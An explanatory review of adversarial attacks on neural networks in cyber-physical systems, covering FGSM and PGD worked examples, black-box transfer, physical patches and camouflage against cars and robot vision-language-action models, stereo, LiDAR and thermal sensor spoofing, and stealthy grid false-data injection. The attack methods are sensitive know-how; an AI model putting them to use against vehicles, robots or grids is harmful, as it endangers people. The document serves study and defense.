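# Adversarial inputs and local robustness verification for neural networks in cyber-physical systems

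## Neural networks in systems that sense and act

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on a physical process. Common examples are cars, aircraft, power grids and robots. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, lists sensing, computation and actuation as the general components and adds that these functions are time-sensitive. In a car, for example, a brake command is wrong if it arrives a second late.

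Engineers increasingly use neural networks in cyber-physical systems. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to data instead of writing the rules by hand. It may turn a camera image into the label "pedestrian", or a radar reading directly into an acceleration. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can make the output wrong. Some researchers look for such changes, while others work on verification, which tries to prove that none exists within a stated range.

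### From the road to the brake and back

In a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, the plant, or physical process under control, consists of the car and the road ahead. It is described by positions, speeds, and the equations of motion that link them. Sensors, such as a radar and a camera, measure part of the plant's state. A network turns the measurements into an estimate, such as "obstacle, 40 metres". A controller turns the estimate into a command, such as a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and an actuator, here the brake, carries it out. The car slows, so the next sensor measurements depend partly on the last command.

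That return path makes the system a closed loop. Lee's *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008) makes feedback loops "where physical processes affect computations and vice versa" central to the definition of a cyber-physical system. Because of the loop, the consequences of an error depend on what happens next. If the network misses the obstacle once and finds it a tenth of a second later, a car at 30 metres per second has travelled 3 metres without braking. If the network keeps missing the obstacle, each new input comes from a state closer to the crash.

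### Networks that interpret and networks that choose

Networks can be used at different points in this loop. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes perception modules from end-to-end controllers. A perception module assigns a label such as "stop sign" to an image, and other software decides what to do. An end-to-end controller maps sensor data to an action without an intermediate label.

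*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a verification tool and tries it on a small controller of the second kind, which runs adaptive cruise control. Radar measures the distance to the car in front and its relative speed. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds.

Proving that a network behaves correctly requires a specification of correct behaviour. An engineer can write one for a cruise controller, which has a handful of inputs with physical units and must, for example, keep the gap to the car ahead above a set distance, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Huang and colleagues regard this missing specification as the main difficulty with image classifiers, which can only be judged against the label a person would give. They therefore start from one image whose label is known and require the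 classifier to give the same label after small changes to that image.

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that learned controllers are already replacing traditional ones. They collected eight simulation models, including cruise control, lane keeping, a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. Each had a conventional version and a version with a network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. The conventional cruise controller uses a model of both cars to predict their motion a short time ahead and uses the prediction to choose its command, while the learned one has no explicit model. On average, the learned versions had 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks, which Yusuf and Gaaloul expect to make verification harder.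 Eight simulation models are thin evidence about deployed systems, but they show the range of tasks for which engineers have built learned controllers.

The networks are also getting much larger. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. Some of these, called vision-language-action models, combine perception and the choice of action in one network. Zheng and colleagues warn that a strong benchmark score for one model does not show that the whole system stays within its limits, and that formal verification has severe scaling problems when applied directly to models this large. The proofs described below are for far smaller networks.

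### What a network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, with no path back. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function. The commonest activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with 0. If v is the list of values in one layer, W is the table of weights leading to the next layer and b is the list of biases, then the next layer's values are ReLU(Wv + b), where the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Once training has set the weights and biases and they are fixed, a network of this kind is an ordinary function, so the same input always gives the same output.

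A neural network performs either classification or regression. In classification, the network computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. In regression, the output is the quantity of interest, such as a distance or a steering angle. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but defining an error in regression requires choosing how large a deviation is acceptable.

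The following network is small enough to work out by hand:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4

The inputs x1 and x2 are two sensor readings, and the car brakes when the output y is above 0. The network has two hidden neurons, one for the sum of the readings and one for their difference. At (1, 1), the sum neuron gives 2 and the difference neuron gives 0, so y = 2 − 0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the car brakes. At (0, 0), y = −0.4, so the car does not brake.

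The two readings affect the output differently. At (0.1, 1) the output is 1.1 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.7, which means "brake"; at (1, 0.1) it is 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.2, which does not. The ReLUs cause this asymmetry. When both readings are positive and x1 is larger than x2, both neurons are on and the formula simplifies to y = 2·x2 − 0.4, so x1 has no effect. When x2 is larger, the difference neuron is off and y = x1 + x2 − 0.4. Every ReLU network consists of linear formulas like these, and which one applies depends on which neurons are on.

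### Adversarial inputs and the box of size epsilon

An adversarial input is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. "Slightly" needs a measure, and the usual measures are norms, which assign a size to a list of changes. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, survey the four common ones. Suppose the example network's reading moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), a change of (0.1, −0.1):

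| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (0.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.2 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | about 0.14 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.1 |

Verification mostly uses the L-infinity norm. A limit of epsilon in this norm lets each input value change by up to epsilon in either direction, independently of the others, so the permitted inputs fill a box around the original, or a square if there are two inputs. For epsilon = 0.1 around (1, 1), both readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the corner (1.1, 0.9) gives y = 1.4, which is still "brake". For epsilon = 0.9, the box contains (1, 0.1), where y = −0.2 and the brake stays off. This point is within the limit, but few people would call losing nine tenths of a reading a slight change, so the meaning of a robustness claim depends heavily on the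 choice of epsilon.

One way to justify a particular epsilon is by sensor precision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an ordinary digital image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. From a security perspective, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that a real attacker would use the whole allowance and aim for the most confident error, so it is a misconception that adversarial inputs must be as close as possible to the original. If no point in the epsilon box around an input makes the output wrong, then neither an attacker nor random sensor noise can cause an error within those bounds.

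### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for very small changes that would alter the label. They found such changes for every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich", and a network that recognised cars failed to recognise them in altered images.

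A network for recognizing handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, had a test error of 1.64%. Changes chosen to cause errors, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 produced an error rate of 5%.

Biggio and Roli trace earlier attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. They also point out that their own group used gradients to fool neural networks in 2013, in parallel with Szegedy's group. Biggio's group wanted to evade malware and spam detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to understand what networks had learned and expected that changing a label would take a visible change to the object or its background.

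Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why a chosen change does so much more than a random one. If every pixel may move by epsilon, the most damaging change moves each one in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so that all the small effects add up. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by epsilon × m × n, which is 784 × epsilon × m for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only √784, or 28, times epsilon × m when the weights are all of similar size. The chosen change is then 28 times as effective with the same limit on every pixel, and the advantage grows with the number of inputs.

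ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected them to be vulnerable in much the same way as linear models. Attacks based on this idea worked and needed little compute. The explanation is simple, though perhaps incomplete, and theorists have continued to study the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Why test accuracy says little about the worst nearby input

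Engineers measure test accuracy by running the network on inputs set aside from the same source as the training data and counting the correct answers. This average estimates what Huang and colleagues call risk, the probability of a misclassification when inputs occur as often as they do in practice. Whether a particular decision is safe depends on the worst point in the neighbourhood of the input, and that point may have almost no chance of occurring naturally. For a digit image, the box around a single test input has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, but the test examines only the input at the centre.

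So a classifier can have high test accuracy and almost no robustness to adversarial changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With epsilon = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%, on digits that people can still read. They compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work only on the kinds of input they were expected to receive. Test accuracy and robustness can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Among the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, the least accurate was a linear one with a 20% test error. It took an average change of 0.14 to make all its answers wrong, against 0.058 for the network with a 1.64% error. The linear classifier is too inaccurate to use in a car, but a buyer who looked only at test accuracy would not learn that the other network was easier to fool.

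Adding random noise to the test inputs does not fix this, as the digit experiment shows. Searching for adversarial inputs is a much better test, but a search that finds nothing is still weak evidence of robustness. According to Biggio and Roli, two researchers reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear malware detector worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and suspected that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. The same researchers later used a gradient-based attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

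### The first proofs

Ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of requires a proof. Early verification tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, too few for most practical uses. Huang and colleagues went further by dividing the region around an image into finitely many steps and searching it exhaustively. This search is guaranteed to find a misclassification if the chosen family of changes can produce one in that region.

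*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that reasons about the ReLUs exactly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in the speeds and courses of two aircraft, and outputs advice to turn or to carry on. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the method in a framework for convolutional networks, the type common in image processing.

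The same group then studied adversarial inputs in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They took one of the aircraft networks and five arbitrary inputs, allowed input changes of size up to 0.018, and checked whether any output score could change by a set tolerance or more. The network passed at three of the five inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, at four with 0.02, and at all five with 0.03. Some failures took seconds to find, but the slowest proof for a single input took 38,161 seconds (more than ten and a half hours) when run sequentially.

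## How adversarial inputs are computed and delivered through sensors

Katz, Barrett and colleagues found some failures of their aircraft network in seconds, while their slowest proofs took hours. Finding a failure takes less computation than proving that none exists, because an attacker needs only one input that makes the output wrong, while a proof has to account for every input in the set being checked. Most attacks find such an input using gradients, which engineers also use to train networks.

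### An attack as an optimisation problem

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. Training changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone. An attacker does the opposite, and changes the input to raise the loss:

maximise J(x + d), with every entry of d between −epsilon and epsilon

Here x is the original input, d is the change and J is the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) allows any perturbation set in place of the box and treats the known attacks as different ways of solving this problem.

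An image has far too many possible changes to try them all, so attacks use the gradient. This is a list of slopes, one for each input value, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A standard algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them together, at little more cost than running the network. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

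x′ = x + epsilon · sign(∇J(x))

∇J(x) is the gradient at x, and "sign" replaces each slope in it with +1, −1 or 0. Every input value with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. If the network were linear across the whole box, x′ would be the point in the box with the highest loss.

An attacker can apply FGSM to the earlier braking network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4, at the input (1, 1) with epsilon = 0.9. The attacker wants the car not to brake, so the loss can be −y. At (1, 1) the input of the difference neuron is exactly 0, where the ReLU has a kink, so the slope depends on whether the neuron counts as on or off. If it counts as on, then y = 2·x2 − 0.4, the gradient of the loss is (0, −2) and its sign is (0, −1). FGSM then leaves x1 unchanged and lowers x2 by 0.9, giving (1, 0.1), where y = −0.2 and the car does not brake.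 If the neuron counts as off, both readings fall to 0.1, and y is again −0.2. No point in the box gives a lower output, so a single step finds the worst input in this example.

A single step also works well on real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits with an epsilon of 0.25, and a network with no special protection misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an epsilon of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

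The slopes at the centre of the box can be misleading near its edge, because some neurons switch on or off along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

x(t+1) = P( x(t) + a · sign(∇J(x(t))) )

The step size is a, and P is the projection, which moves any value outside the box to the nearest edge. With a = 0.3 and the difference neuron on, the input in the braking example moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.7), (1, 0.4) and then (1, 0.1), while y falls from 1.6 to 1.0, 0.4 and then −0.2. A fourth step would reach (1, −0.2), which is outside the box, so the projection returns the point to (1, 0.1).

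PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, but concede that there may be isolated points with a much larger loss that such attacks don't find. Withstanding PGD is therefore good evidence of robustness, but verification still has to determine whether such points exist.

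### What the attacker has to know

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights. A "white-box" attacker has them, and a "black-box" attacker does not. Carmakers do not publish their networks' weights, so an outsider attacking a car is usually a black-box attacker.

Attackers can often fool a network without access to its internals, because an adversarial input that fools one network frequently fools another with a different design or different training data. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute, compute adversarial inputs for it with full knowledge of its internals, and use them on the real target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports training substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters using only 2,000 labels from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed 800 queries to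 attack two commercial classification services, and made Amazon's misclassify 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's 88.94%.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) partly explain why two separately trained vision-language-action models, which control robots, can share a weakness. They recorded the features (the intermediate values that a network computes from an image) of two models on the same images, and found that one linear map from the first model's features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the second's. They then proved that if the map is exact up to a limited error, an attack that shifts the first model's features by a distance D shifts the second's by at least s·D minus that error, where s is the factor by which the map scales the direction it shrinks most. Unless s is close to 0, a large enough shift in the features of the substitute (the first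 model) must therefore also shift those of the target (the second). The bound does not guarantee that this shift will change the robot's action, which is the attacker's goal.

Transferred attacks usually succeed less often than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist attack and then measured how many images they still classified correctly. On the colour photographs, accuracy was 46% against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones, and on digits it was 89% and 95%. An evaluator who tries only transferred attacks will therefore overestimate a network's robustness. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) adds that black-box attacks in general are not guaranteed to succeed. Even so, keeping a model secret is weak protection. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), for instance, patches that divert a car from its route still worked on a driving model whose architecture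 differed from that of the model used to make them.

### Surviving changes of distance, angle and light

FGSM and PGD set every input value directly. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can usually change only an object, such as a road sign, which the camera then turns into pixels. As a car approaches the sign, its size, angle and lighting in the image change, and the camera adds new noise to each frame. An alteration computed for one image often stops working after a slight rotation.

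The usual remedy is to optimise over many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call it expectation over transformation. They choose a range of transformations t, such as rotations, distances and lighting conditions, and solve

maximise: average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · difference(t(x′), t(x)) ]

x′ is the altered object's surface pattern, and t(x′) is the image that the network receives. The first term rewards patterns to which the network assigns the attacker's chosen label across the range of views. The second term penalises visible change, with weight λ. Each optimisation step draws a random batch of views, computes the gradient back through the rendering of each image to the surface pattern, and updates the pattern using the gradient for the whole batch.

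Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle this way, with "rifle" as the target label, and photographed it from varied viewpoints. Of the 100 photographs, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", gave another wrong label to 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. A printed baseball with the target label "espresso" was less successful. The classifier labelled 59 photographs of it as "espresso" and 10 as a baseball. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

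Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Because the method maximises an average, the attack will still fail from some views, but this seldom matters to an attacker who needs most frames rather than all of them. Many physical attacks use a patch, which changes a small part of the image by any amount and so lies outside every epsilon box of a reasonable size. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, notes that precise and continuous effects are difficult when both the car and the object move, because the attacker fixes the patch in advance while the camera's view of it keeps changing.

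### Does the attack exploit the network or the sensor?

An attack exploits a weakness in the network if a person looking at the same sensor data would still read them correctly. If the data themselves are false, the weakness is in the sensor or in the processing before the network, and a better network may not help.

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Where the weakness lies |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch or camouflage | surface of an object | network |
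| Projected image | light falling on an object | network |
| Laser or strong light into the lens | the recorded image | sensor |
| Repeating pattern seen by two cameras | which pixels appear to match | depth calculation, with or without a network |
| False laser or radio echoes | the returning signal | sensor |
| Heat pattern worn by a person | thermal image of the person | network |
| Heat source near a thermal camera | the camera's contrast and calibration | sensor processing |
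| False readings sent to a control centre | the reported numbers | communication and consistency checks |

### Printed patterns and camouflage

A patch on one side of a car is invisible from the other side, and modern driving systems combine images from several cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings, known as a bird's-eye view. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore covered the whole vehicle. They computed a pattern against one bird's-eye-view model in simulation, aiming to erase the car from the map's internal features, not just lower the detector's final score. They then printed the pattern and stuck it on a full-size Audi. Models not used to design the pattern missed the camouflaged car in 51.18% of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint. The physical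 test used 150 samples for each paint scheme, so it establishes that the effect persists after printing and in real light, but gives little indication of how often the car would go undetected over a whole drive.

Attacks can also exploit perspective. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) stretched a picture of a vehicle across the road surface so that it looked three-dimensional from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. They chose the picture's dimensions using one detector and tested it on four others in CARLA, a driving simulator. The illusion fooled one detector in every frame from 9 metres, two from 7 metres and one at 6 metres. This case fits the network column badly because a person who saw the same camera frame might also mistake the picture for a car. Part of the weakness is that a single image contains no direct measurement of depth.

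Vision-language-action models, which follow a spoken or written instruction, give a patch more to disrupt, because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed a square patch 25 centimetres wide on a model called FastWAM and placed it beneath the object that a simulated robot arm had to handle. They ran 400 trials per condition and included a patch with a random pattern, a control that tells a targeted effect apart from mere clutter:

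| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM (not used) | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |

*Share of tasks completed, for one of the two versions of the patch.*

On FastWAM, more than half of the drop in task success came from having any unfamiliar patch in view, as the random control patch showed. LaWAM hardly reacted to the random patch, so nearly all of its drop came from the optimised pattern, even though the attackers never used LaWAM to compute it. In one set of tasks, LaWAM succeeded in all 100 trials with the random patch and in only 20 with the optimised one.

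The patch method of Lu and colleagues, included in these tests for comparison, left LaWAM's success rate at 81%. Attacks therefore do transfer between robot models, but unevenly, depending on which part of the substitute model the attacker disturbs. Liu and colleagues disturbed the last internal values before the model produces an action, whereas Lu and colleagues concentrated on visual features and how the model links them to the instruction.

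Other work assumes an attacker who can see or control less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed a patch from only the opening part of a robot's run and kept it fixed for the rest. The patch significantly lowered task success in simulation and on real robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies natural-looking patches meant to steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses, including when the attacker can only submit images and instructions and observe the resulting actions.

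### Light aimed at cameras

Attackers can project adversarial images instead of printing them. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that project these images onto vehicles, roads and buildings, and one that switches the projector on and off in short bursts to evade anomaly detection software. These attacks exploit the network in the same way as a printed patch, but the attacker can remove the evidence immediately. Their success depends heavily on ambient light.

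Lasers shone directly into a camera lens can distort the recorded image so that the software misreads a traffic light, and infrared light shone into the lens can make a detector report objects that are not there. Small drones often track their movement with a downward-facing camera. Projected light or a laser on the ground can give that camera false stationary features, which makes the drone drift, especially indoors or at low altitude. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that uses no light source, in which scratches on the lens interact with the scene in front of it.

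### False depth in stereo vision

A stereo camera judges distance by comparing two images taken a short way apart. Software finds the same point in both and measures the disparity, which is how many pixels the point has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × separation of the lenses ÷ disparity

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. To measure the disparity, the software must find the same point in both images, but in a regular pattern of stripes each stripe looks like its neighbour. If the software pairs a stripe with the wrong neighbour, the object appears to be 19 metres away when the disparity comes out 4 pixels too small, or 6.8 metres away when it comes out 4 pixels too large.

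*DoubleStar* (2021) exploits false matches by shining two strong lights at a stereo camera. The software matches a light in the left image to a different light in the right image, as if they were one object, and detects a nearby obstacle in empty space.

The most thorough recent test, *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026), uses plain repeating patterns. It traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for calibration, which can bias the matching towards a wrong answer. An attacker who understands this can control the apparent distance of a real obstacle quite finely, without gradients or knowledge of any network. The tests covered two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, one model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2,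 the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) also describes an attack in a driving setting. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. A 0.5-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular software framework for autonomous driving. The evidence for speeds up to 40 km/h comes from the CARLA simulator. The displacements of 20 and 12 metres are the largest on one camera, and a typical error may be smaller. The breadth of the test is more informative than these maximums because classical algorithms and neural networks failed in a similar way.

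Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the same errors can occur without an attacker, for example at a striped fence. Existing defences did not work. The team's defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect when several matches are about equally good, and suppresses the false depth.

These results seem at odds with *DepthVanish*, in which Xing, Cao and colleagues found that simply repeating an optimised texture misled stereo depth estimation in digital images but performed poorly as a physical patch. The two groups built different patterns, and one fitted to a camera's sampling may work in conditions where a texture optimised against a network does not, though neither group tested this explanation directly. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching*, use camouflage instead, covering a whole object with a computed texture that blends it into the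 background of the depth map.

### LiDAR, radar and thermal cameras

LiDAR measures distance by timing a laser pulse. The distance is the speed of light times the echo's return time, divided by 2, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the receiver cannot distinguish a genuine echo from other light that arrives in its listening window. An attacker can therefore corrupt the scan before any neural network processes it, using well-timed pulses to add an object or a flood of rapid pulses to mask the real echoes and remove a pedestrian.

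Modern LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes attacks harder. Engineers first added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). Adaptive attacks still work against some of them. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can insert only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and that creating a convincing false object less than 5 metres from a modern sensor remains difficult.

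A vehicle may also use LiDAR to find its own position by fitting each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked ground vehicles in real-world tests and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three positioning algorithms tested. Such attacks often fail in streets and buildings full of distinctive shapes, because the algorithm can still match many genuine points to the map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) raised the success rate in these places by changing the false points over time. It also introduced a detector that compares the LiDAR position with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

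An attacker can also imitate radar's radio waveform to create false objects or shift the apparent positions of real ones. However, the attacker's signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object requires a transmission strong enough to overwhelm the receiver.

Thermal cameras help vehicles detect people at night. Earlier researchers exploited the detection network by attaching hot and cold patches to a person's clothing so that the network no longer recognised a human shape. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, instead attacked the processing inside the camera, which compresses a wide range of raw values into 256 brightness levels. If temperatures in view run from 10 to 40 °C and the scaling is linear, someone 10 degrees warmer than the background stands out by about 85 levels. If an object at 200 °C enters the view, that difference shrinks to about 13. Manufacturers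 use nonlinear scaling to avoid this, but the study found that a common method of this kind behaves almost linearly when scene temperatures vary widely.

Attackers can also exploit calibration. The camera regularly corrects its pixels for drift, and a heat source present during the correction can leave a ghost image that appears minutes after the source has gone. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%. Changes to the signal processing that runs before the image reaches any network cut the loss in detection score from 50% to 4%.

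A false LiDAR echo has no counterpart in the camera image, so combining sensors should help, but only if the software weighs their disagreement sensibly. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) warns that a system that relies on its thermal camera whenever the ordinary camera is dark lets one false heat signature decide the outcome. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most dealt with a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited. They simulated a coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR that produced a confident phantom object, but did not try it on a vehicle.

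### Falsified measurements in grids and industrial control

Power grids and industrial plants send their measurements over communication networks, where an intruder can replace them without touching a sensor. Grid control centres can defend against this because a grid has more meters than unknown quantities. Their software computes the state that best fits all the readings and rejects any that fit it poorly.

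An attacker can evade this check by changing several readings together. Suppose two meters measure the same flow of 100 megawatts. If the attacker raises one reading to 110, the meters disagree and the software raises an alarm, but if the attacker raises both, the meters agree and the estimate is wrong by 10 megawatts. In the usual linear approximation, untampered readings are z = Hx + noise, where x is the state of the grid and H is a matrix determined by its layout. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings makes them fit the false state x + c exactly as well as the untampered readings fitted x.

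This attack requires control of every meter involved and knowledge of the relevant part of H. Researchers now use neural networks to reduce these requirements. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes how to generate false readings with limited knowledge of the system. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that looks for a lack of noise as a sign that a neural network produced the data.

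An attacker on a power grid alters a few readings, perhaps by a lot, and has to keep them consistent with the physics of the grid, whereas a camera attack limited by epsilon may alter every pixel slightly and independently. Most points in an epsilon box around the grid readings would set off the alarm, and the coordinated change that does the damage may lie far outside the box.

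## How a wrong output becomes a physical hazard

A false meter reading or a misread camera frame does no physical damage until a controller acts on it. In a car, several pieces of software process the network's output before it affects the brakes. They filter out many brief errors, but an error that persists can grow because the car's movement changes what its camera records next.

### From one frame to the brakes

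Suppose a self-driving car's neural network misses a stationary vehicle ahead in one camera frame. The network's output goes to a tracker, which keeps a list of nearby objects and predicts where each should appear in the next frame. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the stationary vehicle is already on the list, the tracker keeps it there for a few frames without a new detection, so one missed frame seldom changes the car's motion.

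The tracker also delays the response to new objects. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) reports that the tracker in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, adds an object after 4 consecutive detections and drops it after 6 consecutive misses. Autoware.AI, another driving package, uses 3 and 5, and a tracker from a research paper uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, 6 misses take 0.3 seconds and 40 take 2 seconds. A higher miss limit helps the tracker keep real objects when detections flicker, but it can also keep a car braking for a falsely detected object.

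### How long an attack has to last

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. If v is 20 m/s and a is 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. If an obstacle is visible from 40 metres, the car can travel for another 15 metres, or 0.75 seconds, before it has to brake. A camera that takes ten frames a second records eight frames in that time, one every 2 metres from 40 metres down to 26. By the ninth frame, at 24 metres, the car can no longer stop in time.

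If one detection were enough to start braking, an attacker would have to hide the obstacle in all eight frames. If the attacker had a 90% chance of success in each frame, independently of the others, the attack would work with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the computer and brakes together took 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would cover 4 more metres, which would leave only six frames and raise the attacker's chance of success to 0.53.

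A tracker that waits for four consecutive detections to filter out false alarms makes an obstacle much easier to hide if it is not yet on the tracker's list. The attacker only has to prevent a run of four detections in the eight frames. An attack with an independent 50% chance of working in each frame would hide the obstacle from a car that brakes at the first detection only 0.4% of the time, but from this tracker 81% of the time.

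All these figures wrongly treat frames as independent. The patch stays the same over a tenth of a second, and the light and viewing angle barely change, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. But the distance shrinks steadily, and an attack may fail every time the car reaches a certain range.

An average success rate of 90% over eight frames means an average of 0.8 failed frames per approach. If the failures bunch together, so that the attack fails on every frame of one approach in ten and on none in the rest, it works on all eight frames in 90% of approaches. If no approach has more than one failure, 80% of approaches contain a failure and the attack works on all eight frames in only 20%. The 90% average is compatible with any probability between 0.20 and 0.90, so nobody can calculate the danger from that average alone.

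### Fooling the detector without moving the car

Research on attacks long reported only per-frame averages. Jia, Lu and colleagues found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) that an attack on the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect the tracker's results, which no existing attack could do. They then designed an attack that targeted the tracker itself and succeeded nearly 100% of the time with three attacked frames on average, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

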